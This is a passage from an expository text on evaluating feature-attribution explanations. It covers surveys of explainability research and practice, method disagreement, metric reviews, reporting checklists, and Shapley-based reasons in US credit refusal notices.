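Separating these causes requires several comparison groups. Suppose people predict a model correctly 55% of the time without explanations and 56% with method M. If a third group reaches 90% with explanations in the same format that the experimenter knows to be correct, M's attributions are probably at fault. If that group reaches only 57%, the task or the display is the obstacle, and the experiment provides little evidence about M. A fourth group with a control explanation would show whether any gain comes merely from closer attention. Colin and colleagues included such a control but no explanation known to be correct. Baer and colleagues used explanations of known correctness but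 did not test a group without explanations.

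## Surveys of current practice and a case from consumer lending

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) analysed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and found that only about 11% reported a user study. They also surveyed people who use explanations in their own projects, and many did not know how to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

### What 617 papers set out to do

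The papers appeared between 2023 and 2025. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each one claimed.

| Claim | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Proposes a new method as its main contribution | 77% |
| Demonstrates a concrete benefit, such as finding a bug | 76% |
| Tests the faithfulness of its explanations | 56% |
| Proposes a new metric | 17% |
| Gives a formal definition of explainability | 11% |
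| Includes a user study | 11% |

Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the model's answers by hand, little more than one per question, and agreed with 22. With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Errors matter most for the small percentages. If the model wrongly answered "yes" for 12% of the papers without a user study, it would report user studies in about 12% of papers even if there were none. Its errors can't be that common on every question, because it found speech applications in fewer than 1% of papers. The gap between 77% and 11% is too large for such errors to explain, but the exact figure of 11% is unreliable.

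The percentages also cover explainability as a whole. Only 18% of the papers were mainly about feature attribution, and about half studied models designed to be interpretable from the start. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a blog post about the survey, Srinivas (2026) explains that the survey included papers whose authors called their work explainability research. He also complains that very few papers consider applications or evaluation. This is hard to reconcile with the 76% and 56% in the table, unless most of those papers showed a benefit only in their authors' own experiments.

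### Thirty-four people who use explanations

The second survey had 34 respondents, 24 from universities and six from industry. Each described a recent project. Feature attribution was the most popular approach, used by 24 people (70.6%), who named 16 techniques. When asked why they had chosen a method, 18 people said it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 said it was popular, and only ten mentioned rigorous research behind it.

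They could give more than one answer about how they had checked that the explanations were correct:

| Check | People |
|---|---|
| Compared the explanation with expert knowledge | 15 |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 13 |
| Used a quantitative metric | 12 |
| Did not check | 8 |
| Ran a user study | 4 |

The most common check measures an explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness to the model. For example, an expert would have rejected LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier, even though that explanation was very likely accurate.

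Fifteen of the 34 respondents (44.1%) said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The respondents were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the 95% interval would run from about 29% to 61%. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond, and 26 of the 34 said the explanations had helped moderately or significantly.

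Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that practitioners ignore metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter for real work. The survey did not ask about this, so the conclusion is a guess. But it fits the experiments in which metrics hardly predicted whether explanations helped people.

### When two explanations disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the explanations conflict. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and towards granting it in another.

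Nearly all the interviewees thought that the sizes of scores from different methods were not comparable. They looked instead at which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. The simplest is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{Feature agreement}=\frac{|T_a\cap T_b|}{k}$$

Here $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the two sets of top features. In a separate online study, 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations and had to say which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

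Sarpong and Commey suggest a more orderly procedure. The analyst first confirms that both methods explain the same output and score the same features, then compares their baselines and their treatment of missing features, and then measures the sampling error. The methods really disagree only if all of these match. This would resolve many conflicts, but not all. In the worked example $2x_1+x_1x_2$, occlusion and the Shapley value match on every point but credit the product differently, and the procedure includes no way to choose between them.

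### Forty-one groups of metrics

In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications that introduced an automatic metric for evaluating explanations, or a variant of one. They sorted the metrics into 41 groups, of which 25 apply to feature attribution. Eighteen groups mainly target faithfulness, while only two deal with whether an explanation stays the same across repeated runs or settings.

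The largest group, with 119 publications, compares explanations with answers the experimenter treats as known. Some of these answers are human annotations, and Dembinsky and colleagues warn that agreement with annotations shows only plausibility. They also found that few metrics come with a threshold for a good score, and that no method of measuring faithfulness is generally accepted.

The review classifies metrics without running them, so its counts reflect which metrics researchers have proposed, not which ones work. Eight of the groups are each based on a single publication, but other papers may have used those metrics, because the review excluded papers that merely reused one.

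### Foundations before new methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to give priority to definitions, required properties, evaluation and practical use, and less to new methods. They don't ask anyone to stop developing methods. Their checklist for authors has five questions:

- Does the paper define precisely what its explanations are for?
- Could an experiment refute its claims?
- Does it test faithfulness in a way that fits the stated purpose?
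- Does it describe a concrete application?
- Does it test the explanations with people in the intended setting?

When experiments with people are too expensive to repeat, they propose validating an automatic metric for one task. A deletion score, for example, would count as evidence that an explanation helps fraud analysts only after an experiment had shown that analysts make better decisions with explanations that score well. This standard is demanding, given that in the fraud-detection audit described earlier, no metric was positively associated even with how clear reviewers found the explanations.

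Moshkovitz and colleagues also answer three objections. One is that many current methods are broken, so it would be better to discard them than to build a theory around them. They reply that the theory they have in mind would set goals and tests for future methods, not prove theorems about existing ones. Another objection is that developing new methods brings useful results sooner. They answer that sound principles would avoid wasted effort in the long run, which is plausible but hard to show in advance.

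The last objection is that foundations might emerge from practice, since engineers built successful neural networks long before anyone had a theory of them. The reply is that anyone could see deep learning's predictions improve, whereas explainability has no such clear sign of progress. This is the most persuasive of the replies, because when metrics rank the same methods in opposite orders, developing more methods would not show what counts as an improvement.

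Srinivas hopes the field will one day have its own ImageNet, a single challenge that everyone accepts as a measure of progress. The joint paper lists such a benchmark as an open problem, but does not advocate a universal one for tests with people, because tasks and users differ. The case for separate benchmarks is stronger than the case for a single one, because even comprehensiveness and sufficiency can require opposite choices.

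### Ten things to report

A more modest reform is to make authors state their choices. In July 2026 Sarpong and Commey proposed a reporting checklist with ten items, and illustrated it with a model of credit risk:

| Item | Answer in the credit example |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Boosted decision trees; one applicant's probability of default |
| 2. Features and display | 14 columns of the dataset |
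| 3. Explanation baseline | 1,000 examples from the training data |
| 4. Treatment of missing features | Marginal replacement |
| 5. Path or sampling design | TreeSHAP, a fast exact algorithm for trees |
| 6. Mathematical properties | Completeness and several others |
| 7. Approximation and randomness | Exact, with no sampling error |
| 8. Sanity checks | Cosine similarity below 0.1 with the scores from a randomised model |
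| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0.012 under noise of 0.1 |
| 10. Known weaknesses | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

A reader could reproduce most of this calculation, which many papers don't allow. But readers could easily trust a completed checklist like this one too much. The scores are exact only for those 1,000 examples, and another 1,000 would give slightly different scores. An infidelity of 0.012 means little without a threshold or a control explanation. The full wording of item 9 also includes a measure of stability, which the example leaves out.

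No item on the checklist covers who will read the explanation or what they will do with it. A lender could therefore complete every item and still compare a refused applicant with the wrong people. Sarpong and Commey offer the checklist as a proposal, "not as a community-ratified standard".

### Is there an official metric?

Seth and Sankarapu cite Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent, and argue that companies will struggle to show compliance until there are standard metrics for explanations. They considered such metrics missing in early 2025. Dembinsky and colleagues also found no agreed standard, but they searched the research literature, not the publications of regulators and standards bodies. Together, the two papers are good evidence that researchers had no common metric, but weaker evidence about what officials have adopted.

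The legal position is clearer for American consumer credit. Since the Equal Credit Opportunity Act was amended in 1976, a lender that refuses an application has had to give the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. According to the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the act, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues observe that this amounts to a legal requirement of faithfulness. But the interpretation does not prescribe a single method for selecting the reasons, and a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

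In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees Regulation B, stated that lenders using complex algorithms have the same duty to give accurate reasons as other lenders. The bureau withdrew this guidance in 2025, along with much of its other guidance, and changed other parts of the regulation in 2026, but the duty remains.

### The Wells Fargo method

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a way to choose the reasons. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the method. It compares the refused applicant, $x^D$, with an approved one, $x^A$, and divides the difference between their scores among the factors:

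$$f(x^D)-f(x^A)=\sum_k E_k,\qquad f(x)=\ln\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of default and $f$ is its log-odds, so a higher score is worse for the applicant. $E_k$ is the Shapley value of factor $k$, with the approved applicant as the explanation baseline. With two factors, calculating it takes four model runs. The factors with the largest $E_k$ become the reasons in the notice.

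Nair and colleagues explain that LIME would not suit this task because the refused and approved applicants may be far apart, and a linear model fitted around one may fit poorly at the other.

### Which approved applicant?

The mathematics works for any $x^A$. Nair and colleagues mention several options, including an applicant with nearly perfect values, one with the median value for each factor, and the nearest point at which the model would approve the loan.

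The choice can change the main reason even in a linear model. Suppose each percentage point of credit utilisation (the share of a credit limit in use) adds 0.04 to the log-odds, and each missing year of credit history adds 0.2. The refused applicant has 80% utilisation and four years of history.

| Approved applicant | Utilisation | Short history | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely approved: 40%, 5 years | 1.6 | 0.2 | Utilisation |
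| Excellent: 20%, 25 years | 2.4 | 4.2 | Short history |

If the lender cited short history in the notice, the applicant might wait for years, even though people with only one more year of history get loans. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the approval line, because a notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. Lawmakers also wanted notices to show applicants where they fell short, which means short of the approval line rather than of perfection.

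The official interpretation supports this view but does not require it. One of its two examples compares the applicant with the average of people at or slightly above the passing score, but the other uses the average of all applicants. The argument therefore has to depend mainly on the purpose of the notice. Nair and colleagues illustrated their method with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each factor, although the method would also work with one nearer the passing score.

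A reference can also be too close to the applicant. The nearest approved point may differ in only one factor, in which case every other factor scores zero by construction. Nair and colleagues add that the approval line is an estimate, and that using a different reference for each applicant is hard to explain to customers. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) averages the Shapley values over several approved applicants, which reduces the dependence on any one of them. The paper notes that the scores still add up exactly even if the references are badly chosen.

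### How to rank a joint effect

Fixing the reference does not settle the order of the reasons. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short history and high utilisation add 4 to the log-odds, but only when they occur together. Delinquency (late payments) adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are. Writing 1 for a bad value and 0 for a good one, the model is

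$$f=\text{constant}+4hu+3d+2.5q$$

The refused applicant has four bad values and the reference has none. The Shapley value splits the joint effect evenly, so short history and utilisation get 2 each, delinquency gets 3 and inquiries get 2.5. A notice with two reasons therefore lists delinquency and inquiries.

Yet correcting either utilisation or history alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than any other single correction. Suppose the applicant's predicted probability of default is 73% and the lender refuses anyone above 10%. Correcting utilisation lowers the probability to 5%, enough for approval. Correcting delinquency lowers it to 12% and correcting inquiries to 18%, so neither is enough. If the credit bureau had recorded the utilisation wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

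Ranking factors by the effect of a single correction would put short history and utilisation on the notice, so the two rankings have a feature agreement of zero. But once the applicant has corrected one of these factors, correcting the other achieves nothing. The table compares three possible notices.

| Reasons in the notice | Average Shapley value | Correlation metric | Fall in log-odds if the applicant corrects both |
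|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 2.75 | 0.69 | 5.5 |
| Delinquency and utilisation | 2.5 | 0.60 | 7 |
| Short history and utilisation | 2 | 0.43 | 4 |

The best pair to correct includes one factor from the joint effect and one from outside it, and neither ranking selects that pair.

The correlation metric comes from a proof by Shanklin and colleagues that, for notices of a fixed length, choosing the factors with the largest Shapley values is the same as maximizing a version of faithfulness correlation. This version replaces the values of random groups of factors with the reference's values, weights the groups as Kernel SHAP does, and correlates the fall in log-odds with the share of the named reasons that were in the group. A lender that tested its notices with this metric would therefore always find that the Wells Fargo method had chosen the best one, and would not learn whether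 the ranking suits applicants.

Correcting one feature at a time fails more seriously when either problem alone triggers the whole penalty, as in the earlier example of $\max(x_1,x_2)$. With $4\max(h,u)$ in place of $4hu$, history and utilisation would both score zero, although together they account for the largest part of the difference. Their Shapley values would still be 2 each, so the Shapley notice is the same whether an applicant needs to fix only one of the two problems or both.

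Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to rank joint effects. The law forbids omitting a principal reason from a notice, but does not define "principal" for factors that act together. Dividing a joint effect among the factors avoids counting it twice, which makes sense if a principal reason is one that accounts for a large share of the difference. But applicants who want to correct an error or improve their chances need to know which changes would matter. There is a good case for putting their needs first, because the notice does not report shares, so dividing the effect correctly adds little to it.

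One solution is to treat short history and utilisation as a single reason. The combined reason scores 4 and goes to the top of the list, and the lender can tell the applicant whether they have to fix one problem or both. Nair and colleagues' method already allows related features to form one factor.

Grouping needs care, however. Suppose a penalty of 6 applies only when a high balance, a low credit limit and a recent missed payment occur together. Each has a Shapley value of 2. If the lender combines balance and limit into "revolving credit", that group and the missed payment get 3 each, not the 4 and 2 that come from adding the separate scores. As *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* points out, software that scores individual fields therefore can't add those scores to get a group's score. An applicant also can't tell from a high score for "revolving credit"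 whether the balance or the limit was the problem. And a lender that chose its groups after seeing the scores could keep an awkward reason off the notice by splitting it in two, so it should fix the groups beforehand.
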